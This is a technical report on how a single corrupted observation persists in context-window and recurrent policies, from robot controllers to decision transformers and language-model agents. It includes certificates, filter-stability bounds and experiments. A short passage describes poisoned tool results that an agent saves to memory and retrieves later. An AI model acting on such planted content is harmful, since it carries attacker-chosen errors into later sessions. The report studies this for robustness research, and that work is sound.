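# How corrupted observations persist in attention-based and long-context policies

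## What a context-window policy is and how a corrupted observation enters it

A context-window policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action using a record of its recent past. This record, called the context window, holds the last K steps of observations, actions and, in some designs, rewards. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models all use versions of this design. Because the network processes the record again at every decision, a false observation that enters the window remains part of the input until it drops out.

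Suppose a wheeled robot drives down a corridor with a distance sensor and sets its speed from a 20-step window. At step 10 the sensor reports the nearest obstacle at 4 metres when it is at 1 metre. Every other reading in the run is correct. At step t the window covers steps t − 19 to t, so the false reading is part of the input to twenty decisions, from step 10 to step 29.

### The agent loop and the need for memory

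Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, treats the robot as an agent interacting with the world in a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the world's current state and picks an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the action helps determine the world's next state. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. For the robot, the state includes the position and speed of everything in the corridor, while the observation is a single distance. The reward might be a point for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision.

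A single observation is rarely enough to identify the state. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities and the agent never sees the state itself. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of the video game Pong, where one screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. Similarly, the robot cannot tell from one distance reading whether the obstacle is approaching. The T-Maze task, which Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) use as a test in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, is a starker case. A cue at the start of a corridor of length 75 indicates which way to turn at the far end, and no later observation repeats it, so a policy that uses only the latest observation can do no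 better than guess.

So the policy needs memory, and memory is what gives a corrupted observation a life beyond its own step. A memoryless robot would act on the false 4 metres once, at step 10, and on a correct reading at step 11. (It might still crash, because it sped up at step 10. But the sensor fault would no longer be misleading it.)

### Stacked frames, recurrent states and attention windows

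The simplest memory is a short stack of recent observations. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, which takes the last four game screens as input and estimates the future reward of each possible action. Each new screen replaces the oldest one, a practice that *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) finds is nearly universal in the field. A robot with a four-reading stack would have the false distance in its input at steps 10 to 13.

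A recurrent policy stores a fixed-size list of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of the raw history. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the latest observation. Hausknecht and Stone built such a policy by replacing one layer of the deep Q-network with an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. In this design the false distance enters the state once, at step 10, and the network never reads it again. Later updates may remove its influence or preserve it, depending on what the network learned, so it is not certain to be gone by any particular step. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues chose a recurrence whose central operation preserves the length of the state vector, so that information can survive long sequences. The same operation can also preserve false information.

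Some early evidence suggests that recurrent networks cope better with bad input. Hausknecht and Stone trained recurrent and non-recurrent networks on normal games, then blanked out screens at random. Both lost a good deal of their score, but the recurrent network kept more of it, averaged over nine games. A blank screen is an easier fault to handle, though, because the network can learn to recognise it as missing, whereas a false reading of 4 metres looks like any other reading.

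This report concerns memory held in an attention window. Like a frame stack, the window keeps the raw past, usually over more steps, but the network recalculates the weight of each past entry at every decision. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, feed the last k observations to a network of this type and use its output to pick the next action.

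Real systems mix these designs, so the step at which a bad reading leaves the input is no longer fixed. *MEM* (2026), a memory system for robots, combines a dense short-term video memory with compressed long-term text notes. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) picks a window of 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps at each decision and shortens it when the longer history looks unreliable. If the robot cut its window to 5 steps, the false reading would be out of its input by step 15. *Beyond Sliding Windows* lets the agent learn which observation to drop, which could remove the false reading early or, if the reading looks important, keep it well past step 29.

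### Attention and the decision transformer

Attention, in the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard, is a weighted average whose weights the network computes. The network turns each entry in the window (a token) into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it scores every token that one can attend to by taking the dot product of the first token's query with the other's key, then scales the scores by a constant. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Policies of this kind add a causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones, and stack several such layers.

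The softmax never gives the robot's false reading a weight of exactly zero, and that weight depends partly on the reading's own content, because the network computes the key from it. In a simplified example where attention runs over only twenty distance readings, the false one gets 5% of the weight if all the scores are equal. If its score is 3 higher than each of the others, it gets 51%, and the nineteen correct readings share the rest. The length of the window alone therefore does not determine whether one false reading dominates a decision or barely affects it.

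The best-known policy of this type is the decision transformer, which *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed as a way to learn from recorded behaviour. It treats a run as a sequence to continue, as a language model continues a text. Each step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go (the total reward still wanted from this step on), the state and the action. The network reads the last K steps, up to 3K tokens, and predicts the next action. In training, it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded stretches of K steps. The original paper writes "states", but the same layout works with observations, as in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), where the window ends in the current observation.

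At test time a short program runs the loop:

1. The user sets a target return, and the environment supplies the first observation.
2. The network reads the window and outputs an action.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new observation.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new entries and cuts the window to its last K steps. Then the loop goes back to the second step.

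Nothing in this loop checks or revises old entries. The program appends the robot's false reading at step 10 and removes it when trimming the window for step 30. The actions the robot chose under the reading's influence are also tokens, and because they entered the window later, some remain after the reading is gone.

Shortening the window would remove a corrupted observation sooner, but it can also make the policy perform much worse. Chen and colleagues used K = 20 for three simulated walking and running tasks, K = 50 for Pong and K = 30 for three other Atari games. When they cut the window to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout, from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 2.5 to 0.6 on Seaquest, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. Only Qbert hardly changed, falling from 15.1 to 13.6. The large drops are a little surprising, since each "state" in these games was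 already a stack of frames and should have contained what the policy needed. They hypothesize that the training data mixes many players, and the window lets the network work out which one it is imitating. If so, a false reading could both misplace an obstacle and make the robot's history look like that of a different, perhaps more reckless, driver. In another of their tasks, where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, the window spans the whole episode, so a corrupted observation would stay in it until the episode ended.

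### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model fits the same pattern, with its transcript as the context window and a false tool output as a corrupted observation. *AgentOCR* (2026) represents the agent's history as alternating observations and actions, and the model samples its next action given the task instruction and that whole history. Observations include the outputs of software tools, while actions are text and may include written reasoning as well as tool calls. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) defines the agent's state as the task prompt plus a conversation history that grows with every step.

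One difference is that there is often no small fixed K, so if a language model drove the robot by calling a distance-measuring tool, the false result from step 10 could stay in the transcript until the end of the run. Another is that the model may copy the false result into its own reasoning. Once it has written "the path is clear for 4 metres" there, deleting the tool output no longer removes the error.

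Long transcripts take a lot of compute to process, so the software around the model often manages them. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), the agent's internal view of its history can result from truncation, summarisation, retrieval from a memory store or updates to a hidden state. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit memory with its own update rule to the standard model. A summary written at step 20 could restate the false distance and so preserve it after the original entry is gone.

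### Who corrupts what, and when

Proofs about corrupted observations must specify what the corruption can do, usually by imagining an attacker. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the attacker replace the state that the agent sees with another from a permitted set of nearby states. The true state is unchanged, and the environment continues from it. In their example, a car hits a wall because it steers by a faulty GPS position. The attacker also represents the worst case of ordinary sensor error, so a guarantee against it covers milder errors within the same limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that the partially observable model above cannot express such an attacker, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance rather than chosen to cause the most harm.

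Their attacker looks only at the current state. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) lets the attacker base each corruption on everything that has happened so far, but gives it a perturbation budget for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared corruptions must be at most B. A budget of 3 allows the robot's single error of 3 metres at step 10, or an error of about 0.67 metres at each of twenty steps. An attacker that can choose when to use its budget will do so when the corruption causes the most harm, for instance just before the robot reaches the obstacle.

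This kind of attack, on observations while the policy is running, is easy to confuse with two others. One is corruption of the training data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, added noise to 30% of the recorded steps from which a decision transformer learns, and found it remarkably robust compared with older methods. That result concerns what the network learns from bad records. A robot trained on noisy logs may then run with a perfect sensor, and a robot trained on clean logs may meet a bad reading at step 10, so robustness in one case does not establish it in the other. (Xu and colleagues test the combination separately.)

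The other is rewriting stored memory, where someone gains access to the robot's buffer at step 15 and changes what it recorded at step 10, or adds an entry that no sensor produced. The two are harder to separate for language-model agents with a lasting memory store. In the attack that *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies, the attacker controls the content of one tool result and cannot touch the memory system, but the agent itself may save the poisoned result and retrieve it in later sessions. This is still a corrupted observation, but with a much longer window. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that generous saving and retrieval, which help agents with long tasks, also give such attacks more openings.

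Kumar, Levine and Feizi separate observation from memory by assuming what can be called write-once corruption. Their policies read several frames at a time, and the attacker may alter each frame "only once", when it first arrives. The altered frame then stays the same for as long as the policy uses it. In the robot example, the false reading of 4 metres remains in place for all twenty decisions, and the attacker cannot change it to 2 metres at step 17, even if that would do more damage there. The error also counts against the attacker's budget only once. If each of the twenty uses counted separately, the same reading would use up about 13.4 of the budget instead of 3. Kumar and colleagues rely on this when they apply their theorem about total reward to policies with several frames of input. The assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor or a poisoned web page, but not where an intruder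 can edit the buffer.

### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate is a proof that corruption within stated limits cannot do more than a stated amount of harm.

A per-decision certificate proves that one action, or one value estimate, stays within bounds under every allowed corruption. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) assume that an obstacle's true position may lie anywhere within a set distance of the reported one. For each action, they compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's estimate of future reward across those possible positions, and their robot takes the action with the highest bound.

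A whole-episode certificate proves that total reward or safety over a complete run stays above a threshold under every allowed corruption. Individual actions may still change under attack, as in the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues.

When a policy uses a context window, even a per-decision proof must specify which inputs may be wrong. If it allows for error only in the newest reading, then at step 15 it assumes the false 4-metre reading from step 10 is correct.

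## How long one corrupted observation keeps acting: windows compared with recurrent states

The effect of the robot's false distance reading depends on how much weight it has in each later decision, and for how long. A policy with a 20-step window reads the false distance twenty times and a recurrent policy reads it once, but these counts are a poor way to compare the safety of the two designs.

### The weight of one reading over time

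Suppose the robot sets its speed from an average of its distance readings. Real policies do much more than average, but an average is enough to show the time course. (Apart from results with a named source, the numbers in this comparison are original calculations from the definitions.)

A plain average over K = 20 readings gives each one a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. The false reading is 3 metres too high, so the average is 0.15 metres too high for twenty decisions, after which the error is exactly zero.

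A running average, which is about the smallest recurrent state possible, stores a single number and updates it at each step to 0.95 times the old average plus 0.05 times the new reading. The false reading again arrives with weight 0.05, but k steps later its weight is 0.05 × 0.95^k, which halves roughly every 13.5 steps and never reaches zero. After twenty decisions, the plain average has dropped the false reading, but 36% (0.95^20) of the reading's total influence on the running average is still to come. The robot's error doesn't fall below a centimetre until step 63.

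The weights on a corrupted reading add up to 1 over all decisions in both designs, as they do for any average whose weights depend only on a reading's age. The running average spreads the same total over a longer time.

In softmax attention, by contrast, a reading's weight depends on its content. Suppose a window holds K readings, and the false reading's score exceeds the others' by m, with the others all equal. The false reading's weight is then e^m / (e^m + K − 1). With m = 5, the weight is 0.89 in a window of 20 and 0.13 in a window of 1,000. The table assumes a full window and a margin that stays constant while the false reading is in it.

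| Memory | Weight on arrival | Weight 20 steps later | Total over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, K = 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Running average, factor 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Softmax, K = 20, m = 5 | 0.89 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Softmax, K = 1,000, m = 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 129 |

A longer window reduces the false reading's weight in each decision but keeps the reading for so many more decisions that its total weight rises, towards a limit of e^m, or about 148. The total is the better guide when the robot is drifting slowly off course, but if it is about to hit a wall, one decision with weight 0.89 is enough to cause a collision.

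Diluting the false reading in a longer window also gives weak protection. To take half the weight, the false reading must outscore the others by ln(K − 1), which is 2.9 for a window of 20 and 6.9 for a window of 1,000. Making the window fifty times longer therefore increases the required margin by only 4. If the network instead scores the false reading 5 below the rest, the reading gets a weight of 0.0004 in the 20-step window, far less than either average gives it.

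Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) compare windows with running averages in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*. They code each observation as a one-hot vector and prove that if two histories share their last m observations, their running averages differ by at most √2 × λ^m, where λ is the fraction kept at each step. For λ = 0.95 and m = 20 this bound is 0.51, whereas two 20-step windows would be identical. They also prove that windows and running averages are equally efficient to learn from if and only if λ is below 1/2. With larger λ, the running average can be much more efficient, for example in the T-Maze, where a policy has to remember one early cue. However, an error loses half its weight at each step when λ = 1/2 and less than half when λ is larger, so errors last longer in the running averages that have an advantage over windows.

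### When a recurrent state loses an error

The running average loses its error because each update multiplies the old value by 0.95. The general version of this property is contraction. Suppose two copies of a recurrent network receive identical inputs from step 11 on, but only one has the false reading in its history. If every update multiplies the gap between their states by at most L, where L < 1, the gap after k steps is at most L^k times its original size.

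Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network with this property stable, and prove that it is close to a window policy even though its design doesn't specify a window. A copy of the network that starts from a blank state and reads only the last k inputs ends up within ε of the full network's state once k is at least log(a / ((1 − L)ε)) / log(1/L), where a limits how far any one input can move the state. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, this formula gives an effective window of 149 steps for L = 0.95 and 8 steps for L = 0.5 (our calculation).

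Recurrent networks do not contract by default. Miller and Hardt trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on four sequence tasks, and all the unconstrained networks violated the contraction condition. When they retrained the networks with the condition enforced, the plain networks did about as well as before, but the LSTM's perplexity in predicting words (lower is better) rose from 95.7 to 113.2. They also found that networks that violate the condition in general often satisfy it on the data they encounter. This is more reassuring about ordinary sensor noise than about attackers, who can choose inputs unlike that data.

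Repeated errors are harder to contain than a single one. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, consider a disturbance of size b at every step, so that the error at the next step is at most L times the current error plus b. If L is below 1, the error settles at no more than b/(1 − L). With L = 0.95 and b = 1 centimetre, this limit is 20 centimetres. At L = 1 there is no such limit. A single error keeps its full size, repeated errors can add up, and only an informative observation from outside can correct them. If such observations arrive every H steps and each reduces the error to κ times its size, the error stays below roughly Hb/(1 − κ).

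Remembering requires L = 1. In the T-Maze with a 75-step corridor, a state that is multiplied by 0.95 at each step has 2% of the cue left at the turn. Forgetting fast enough to clear the robot's false reading would also clear the cue.

Zhang and Xu prove a theorem about this conflict. They call two hidden states equivalent if both lead to the same predictions about all possible futures. A correction that doesn't change the predictions can remove differences between equivalent states but must keep all other differences. If the hidden state has d dimensions and k of them affect these predictions, such a correction can eliminate at most d − k independent directions. In one experiment, the state held one remembered number and two coordinates of noise. Shrinking all three by a factor of 0.78 raised the error in the remembered number from 0.108 to 0.574, while removing only the noise coordinates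 did no damage. Memories with a finite set of possible values are easier to protect. In a machine with eight states, replacing the noisy hidden state with the nearest valid one cut the state error from 0.670 to 0.187.

These experiments add noise to the hidden state, which is a different fault from a corrupted observation. Noise can push the state to a value that no real history would produce, and a corrector can detect that. A false reading of 4 metres produces the same state that a true reading of 4 metres would have, so a corrector that preserves what the state predicts will also preserve the error.

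### How fast a good memory should forget

How quickly a memory can discard old information without losing something it needs depends on the environment. The ideal recurrent state for a partially observable problem is the belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. A filter updates the belief with Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Researchers have long studied filter stability, meaning how quickly two filters with different starting beliefs converge when they receive the same observations. Filter stability matters for corruption because the false reading at step 10 produces a wrong belief, which becomes the starting belief for step 11.

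*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) uses a result in which randomness in the world brings two beliefs into agreement. The result relies on the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a probability table overlap, with one row per state. Each pair of rows has a total, found by adding up the smaller entry in each column, and the coefficient is the lowest of these totals. It is 0 if some pair of rows has no overlap and 1 if all rows are identical. Let δ(T) be the coefficient for the world's next state, under the least favourable action, and δ(Q) the coefficient for the sensor's readings. After n steps, the expected gap between the two beliefs is at most 2αⁿ, where α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q)) and a gap of 2 is total disagreement.

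For example, with the made-up values δ(T) = 0.6 and δ(Q) = 0.5, α is 0.6 and the gap is below 0.0001 after twenty steps. If δ(T) is 0.25 instead, α is 1.125, so the bound grows with time and guarantees nothing. If different states always lead to different next states, δ(T) = 0 and the bound never helps.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, derive forgetting from the sensor instead and assume nothing about how the world moves. They require that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations predicted from them differ by at least γ times as much. The expected gap between the beliefs after t steps is then at most (1 − γ⁴)^t × S, where S is the number of states. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random one otherwise has γ = 1/2. With 100 states, this bound takes 61 steps to drop below total disagreement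 and 108 to drop below 0.1 (original calculations from their formula). Actual forgetting may be much faster than the proof guarantees.

Both papers use these results to justify short windows. If old evidence stops mattering, a policy that reads only recent steps loses little. Kara and Yüksel show that, under some further conditions, the loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) bases its learning method on the same fact, since a belief computed from only the last L actions and observations is close to the true belief when L is large enough.

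Filter stability has several gaps as a defence against corruption. The bounds hold on average over the observations the world produces, whereas a certificate has to hold for every sequence an attacker could cause. Kara and Yüksel remark that agreement on every sequence, however unlikely, is generally unattainable. The bounds also assume that everything after the bad reading is correct, and that the filter knows the true probabilities, which a trained network at best approximates.

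The results also limit how wrong the belief may be. Golowich and colleagues compare the true belief with a uniform one, which favours no state and so is not confidently wrong. Kara and Yüksel require the wrong belief to give some probability to every state that is possible under the true belief. Suppose the robot's sensor model treats a reading of 4 metres as impossible when the obstacle is at 1 metre. If the obstacle is at 1 metre and the sensor falsely reads 4, the probability of the true position drops to zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so later readings cannot raise that probability again. It can rise only if the model allows for the obstacle having moved.

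In worlds with little randomness, the best memory forgets slowly. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) design a memory for worlds that follow a fixed pattern except for an irregular jump with small probability ε. At each step, the memory keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its old evidence and adds new evidence with weight δ. A smaller δ makes it less sensitive to noise in the observations but slower to notice jumps. In their two-state example, δ = 0.7/ln(1/ε) was one of the settings that worked well. By this report's own calculation, an observation at that setting keeps 1% of its initial weight after twenty steps if jumps come once in 30 steps on average, and 7% if they come once in 250. When the next state is a coin toss, the best filter uses only the latest observation, so a false one stops affecting it after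 one step.

If the world is fully predictable, Zhao and colleagues' optimal memory adds up the evidence from every observation and discards none of it. This is the L = 1 case, but later readings can still offset an error. Their example sensor is right 90% of the time, so a false reading shifts the log-odds by ln 9, about 2.2, in the wrong direction, and the next true reading shifts them back by the same amount. The false evidence stays in the sum, but each further true reading makes it matter less.

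That recovery depends on how much each new observation reveals. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) construct a world with two groups of states, where the state changes at random within its group but never leaves it. Half of the observations narrow the state down to two candidates, one from each group. The other half are one of two symbols whose probabilities barely depend on the group. This sensor is informative by a measure very similar to Golowich and colleagues', but the number of steps needed to forget a wrong belief grows in proportion to the number of states. In an original calculation with 100 states in each group, an agent that is 90% sure of the wrong group needs about 880 steps of evidence, on average, to return to even odds. A false message about which group the agent is in would therefore do lasting harm, although a single false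 symbol does little because it carries so little evidence.

Dobson and colleagues also give a planning method that achieves close to the best possible reward in such worlds without relying on forgetting, so good performance does not show that old errors fade.

### Effects that outlast the window

The window's cutoff removes only the entry itself. The entry's effects can persist in at least four ways, so the cutoff is less simple than it looks next to all these conditions. Except for the experiment on cached keys, what follows is original reasoning from how these systems work, not measured results.

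The robot's own actions can carry an error past the window, since they enter it later than the corrupted reading that influenced them. With K = 20, the action from step 29 remains in the input until step 48, and the action chosen at step 48 can depend on it and remain until step 67. A window policy that reads its own past actions is therefore a recurrent system with the whole window as its state, so whether its errors shrink over time again depends on whether that system is contracting. If the robot sets each speed to 90% of its previous speed plus 10% of what the sensor suggests, an error in speed shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, whatever the window length. If the robot repeats its last speed, the error never shrinks.

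A decision transformer has another store outside the window, the running return-to-go. If the program that updates it misreads one reward as 4 instead of 1, every later return-to-go is 3 too low until the episode ends. The distance error causes this only if the program computes rewards from the same sensor. From step 30 on, all twenty return-to-go values in the window are 3 too low, and the differences between them are correct again, so the values show no sign of the error. The return-to-go is a running sum with L = 1, and the standard loop does not correct the error.

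How long a false reading persists also depends on how the program trims the transformer's memory. The decision transformer recomputes everything from its last K steps, so an entry that leaves the window no longer affects the network's computation. Many other systems save time by storing the keys and values that each layer has already computed and dropping only the oldest. With a window of 20, the second layer's key for step 29 still depends on the reading from step 10, because the first layer could attend to that reading when the key was computed. Each layer can carry information K − 1 steps further, so with four layers the false reading can affect outputs up to step 86.

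*State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) measured leakage of this kind in small language models that keep a limited set of text chunks and learn which ones to drop. The models were asked for facts whose source chunk was no longer in memory. When a chunk still in memory had been processed while the source was present, the models gave exact answers to 63.1% of the questions. When the connection ran through two such steps, the figure was 46.8%. These cases made up only 2.9% and 1.3% of the examples, respectively, and the paper calls the effect real but small. The percentages do not transfer to a robot with a sliding window, because the task was text retrieval and the dropping rule was learned, but they show that information can remain after its entry is deleted from a cache.

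A corrupted observation can also have lasting effects on the robot's physical situation. By step 30 the robot has been driving too fast for some time, and it may be too close to the obstacle to stop, or may already have hit it. This can happen even if every reading from step 11 on is correct and the memory is clean, so no change to the memory would undo the damage.

### A test with three runs

Damage from memory and damage in the world both appear as lost reward, so comparing a clean run with a corrupted one cannot separate them. An experimenter with a simulator can separate them by adding a third run and starting all three from the same point with the same random numbers.

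1. In the clean run, every reading is correct.
2. In the corrupted run, the sensor reports 4 metres instead of 1 at step 10.
3. The repaired run is identical to the corrupted run up to a chosen step, say step 15. There the experimenter replaces the false reading in memory with the true one, and the run continues.

At step 15, the robot has the same position and speed in the corrupted and repaired runs, and only its memory differs. Any later gap between those two runs is the effect of memory. The gap between the repaired and clean runs is the effect of what had already happened by step 15. For example, if the clean run earns 100 points, the corrupted run 60 and the repaired run 85, then the false reading lowered the score by 40 points, 25 through memory after step 15 and 15 through what had happened by then.

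The repair has to correct everything computed from the false reading. In a window policy that recomputes from its input, overwriting one entry is enough. For a recurrent policy, the experimenter must rerun the network on the corrected history from step 10. For a transformer that stores keys and values, the experimenter must recompute them. If the reward was also wrong, the return-to-go needs correcting too.

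The repair leaves the record of past actions unchanged because it is accurate, since the robot did speed up at steps 10 to 14. Any influence of that record therefore counts as an effect of the world. Replacing it with the actions from the clean run would isolate that influence, but the history would no longer match how the robot had moved, and the policy might react to the mismatch.

The choice of step 15 also matters, because the later the repair, the more the corrupted reading has already affected the world through the policy's actions. A repair at step 30 tests whether the policy depends only on its last twenty steps. If it does, the reading has already left the input and the repaired and unrepaired runs must be identical. Any difference means the policy is storing information elsewhere, such as in a cache or a running total. Researchers have used repaired histories with language models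 for a similar purpose.

### Whether a window can outvote the error

There is still a good case that the window is safer, because it keeps the readings separate. Suppose the robot corrects its last twenty readings for its own motion, so that they all estimate the same distance, and then takes the median, which is the midpoint between the tenth and eleventh readings in sorted order. Up to nine readings can be wrong by any amount and the median will still lie within the range of the correct ones, so a single false reading has little effect whether it is 4 metres or 4,000.

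One can also argue that a window makes recovery possible because the policy rereads old observations at each decision. If a fault message at step 17 reports that the sensor had failed at step 10, a policy with a window still has the step 10 reading and can discount it. The network recomputes its attention weights at each decision, so an entry that had 89% of the weight at step 16 can have almost none at step 18. An engineer can also open the buffer and delete the entry. Even if nobody notices the fault, the reading leaves the input on schedule, with no assumption about contraction or informative sensors. In a recurrent state, an update blends the false distance into a few hundred numbers, and no label shows which part of them came from step 10. The reading can't then be separated out, so the fault message arrives too late to be of use.

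The last claim holds for compact learned states, which are the usual kind, but not for all recurrent states. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is rational and no observation's code is a linear combination of the others, every finite history produces a different running average. The whole history could therefore be recovered from the average in principle, but the differences become tiny in practice. For λ = 0.95, two histories that share their last 100 observations give running averages at most 0.0084 apart, so a function that separates them by one unit has to be very steep. Correcting the running average takes only one subtraction, however, if the corrupted observation's step and true value are known. A trained nonlinear network has no such formula, but its state can be recomputed by replaying a log if the system keeps one. A large enough recurrent state could also hold the last twenty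 readings separately.

The case for the window also depends heavily on using the median, whereas softmax attention computes a weighted average that includes every reading. If the weights stayed fixed, an attacker could shift an attention layer's output by any amount with a large enough false value. The layer resists this only if the network has learned to give suspicious readings low scores. It might well learn the opposite, because an obstacle that suddenly appears also produces a reading unlike the others, and a robot that ignored it would crash. The median also ignores a real change until new readings fill about half the window, which takes about ten steps in the example.

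Voting also needs several readings of the same thing. The T-Maze gives only one cue, so if that cue is false, neither a window nor a recurrent state contains other readings to outvote it.

A small recurrent memory, however, makes robustness to corruption easier to prove. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, study controllers whose memory is always in one of a finite number of nodes. They ask how far the sensor's probabilities can drift before the controller's expected reward falls below a threshold, even if the drift can depend on everything that has happened so far. They prove that a drift that depends only on the state, the action and the current memory node can do as much harm as one that depends on the full history, and that the worst-case reward can then be computed in polynomial time. In theory, a window is also such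 a memory, with one node for each possible content. But a window of twenty readings with ten possible values each has 10^20 nodes, which is too many for this computation, so a proof about a window has to bound the effect of corruption in some other way.

Training on clean data doesn't reward a policy for using its other observations to override a false one, though a policy could still learn to do this with attention. Experiments can test whether trained policies do. Some of these experiments replace attention with a recurrent mechanism and keep the rest of the policy unchanged.

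## Experiments on decision transformers and other reinforcement-learning policies with a context window

Researchers have corrupted the inputs of decision transformers in several ways, with results ranging from almost no drop in performance to complete loss of control. Most of these experiments corrupt many steps and report one score per run. That score measures how well a policy performs overall under corruption, but not how much of the damage came from old observations still in the window.

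### Training on corrupted records

The most detailed numbers are for corrupted training data. Xu and colleagues used nine simulated tasks. In three of them (from the MuJoCo simulator) a simple body runs or hops, in three a robot arm works in a kitchen, and in three a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves an object. To make data scarce, they kept only 10% of the recorded episodes for the running and hopping tasks and 1% for the hand tasks. They then corrupted 30% of the states, the actions or the rewards, one type at a time. They added random noise of up to one standard deviation to each dimension of a corrupted state, and replaced each corrupted reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Every decision transformer had a context window of K = 20 steps.

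The table gives average scores, where 100 is roughly an expert's score. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions using only the current state. Robust IQL, which was adapted to corrupted data, comes from an older family of methods that estimate the future reward of each action.

| Method | Corrupted states | Corrupted actions | Corrupted rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 27.2 | 26.6 | 38.9 | 31.1 |
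| Robust IQL | 25.4 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Decision transformer | 46.0 | 38.5 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 53.6 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 57.8 |

The window may not explain the whole gap between 31.1 and 45.1, because the decision transformer also has a different kind of network from behaviour cloning and receives the return-to-go. Its lead over robust IQL also depended on scarce data. With the full records for the running tasks, the two averaged 48.9 and 47.0.

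The Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques to the plain one. Embedding dropout is the one aimed at false inputs, and it works during training as follows:

1. A linear layer turns each return-to-go, state and action into a vector of features, and the program adds a vector that encodes the time step.
2. For each of these vectors, the program draws a random list of zeros and ones of the same length. The chance of a zero at each position was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the task.
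3. The program multiplies the vector by the list, which erases the features at the zeros.
4. The transformer predicts the action from what remains, and training adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the recorded action.

Embedding dropout removes different features each time the same stretch of data comes up, so the network can't learn to depend on any one of them. Erasing whole states, or single dimensions of the raw state, worked less well in a test with corrupted states. Xu and colleagues attribute this to corrupted records having less redundant information. Embedding dropout rates of about 0.5 and above also hurt performance.

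The other two techniques deal with corrupted training targets. Corrupted targets tend to produce large prediction errors, so Gaussian weighted learning reduces the influence of examples with large errors by multiplying the loss on each example by e^(−βδ²), where δ is the network's current prediction error. With β = 1, an example with an error of 0.5 keeps 78% of its weight and one with an error of 2 keeps 2%. Iterative data correction starts halfway through training and uses the network's predictions to replace recorded actions or rewards that look like outliers. It does not correct states, and neither technique is used once the policy is running.

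Training on corrupted states could still help a policy cope with false states that persist in its context. A training stretch of 20 steps contains six false states on average, while the actions to be predicted are correct. A false state also stays the same in every stretch that includes it, just as under write-once corruption. The network is therefore trained to predict the right action with false entries in its history. The scores in the table don't measure whether it learned to do so, because the observations were correct when the policies ran.

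### Noise at every step, and longer histories

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues added noise at run time. They trained the policies on records with corrupted states, actions and rewards, then perturbed every observation at scales of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The milder test used random noise. In the harsher test, the program drew 50 noisy copies of the current state and gave the policy being tested the one that most changed the action of a separately trained policy. The plain decision transformer's performance dropped markedly as the scale rose. The robust version stayed stable on the kitchen and hand tasks even at 0.5, but Xu and colleagues left improvements on the running tasks for later work.

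This doesn't isolate persistence, because after the first twenty steps every state in the window is false. A bad action at step 30 could come from the newest state, from the nineteen older ones, or from the position that earlier bad actions led to. The harsher attack is also a weak test of memory, because the separate policy acts on the current state alone. The search therefore selects only for immediate harm and would miss a false reading that does little harm now and a lot later.

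Noise at every step can even favour a policy that handles a single error badly. When the robot averages its last twenty distance readings, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre mostly cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.22 metres, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The single false reading from step 10 shifts the average by only 0.15 metres, but always in the same direction, so a robot that stays on course under the noise might still drift steadily off it after the single error.

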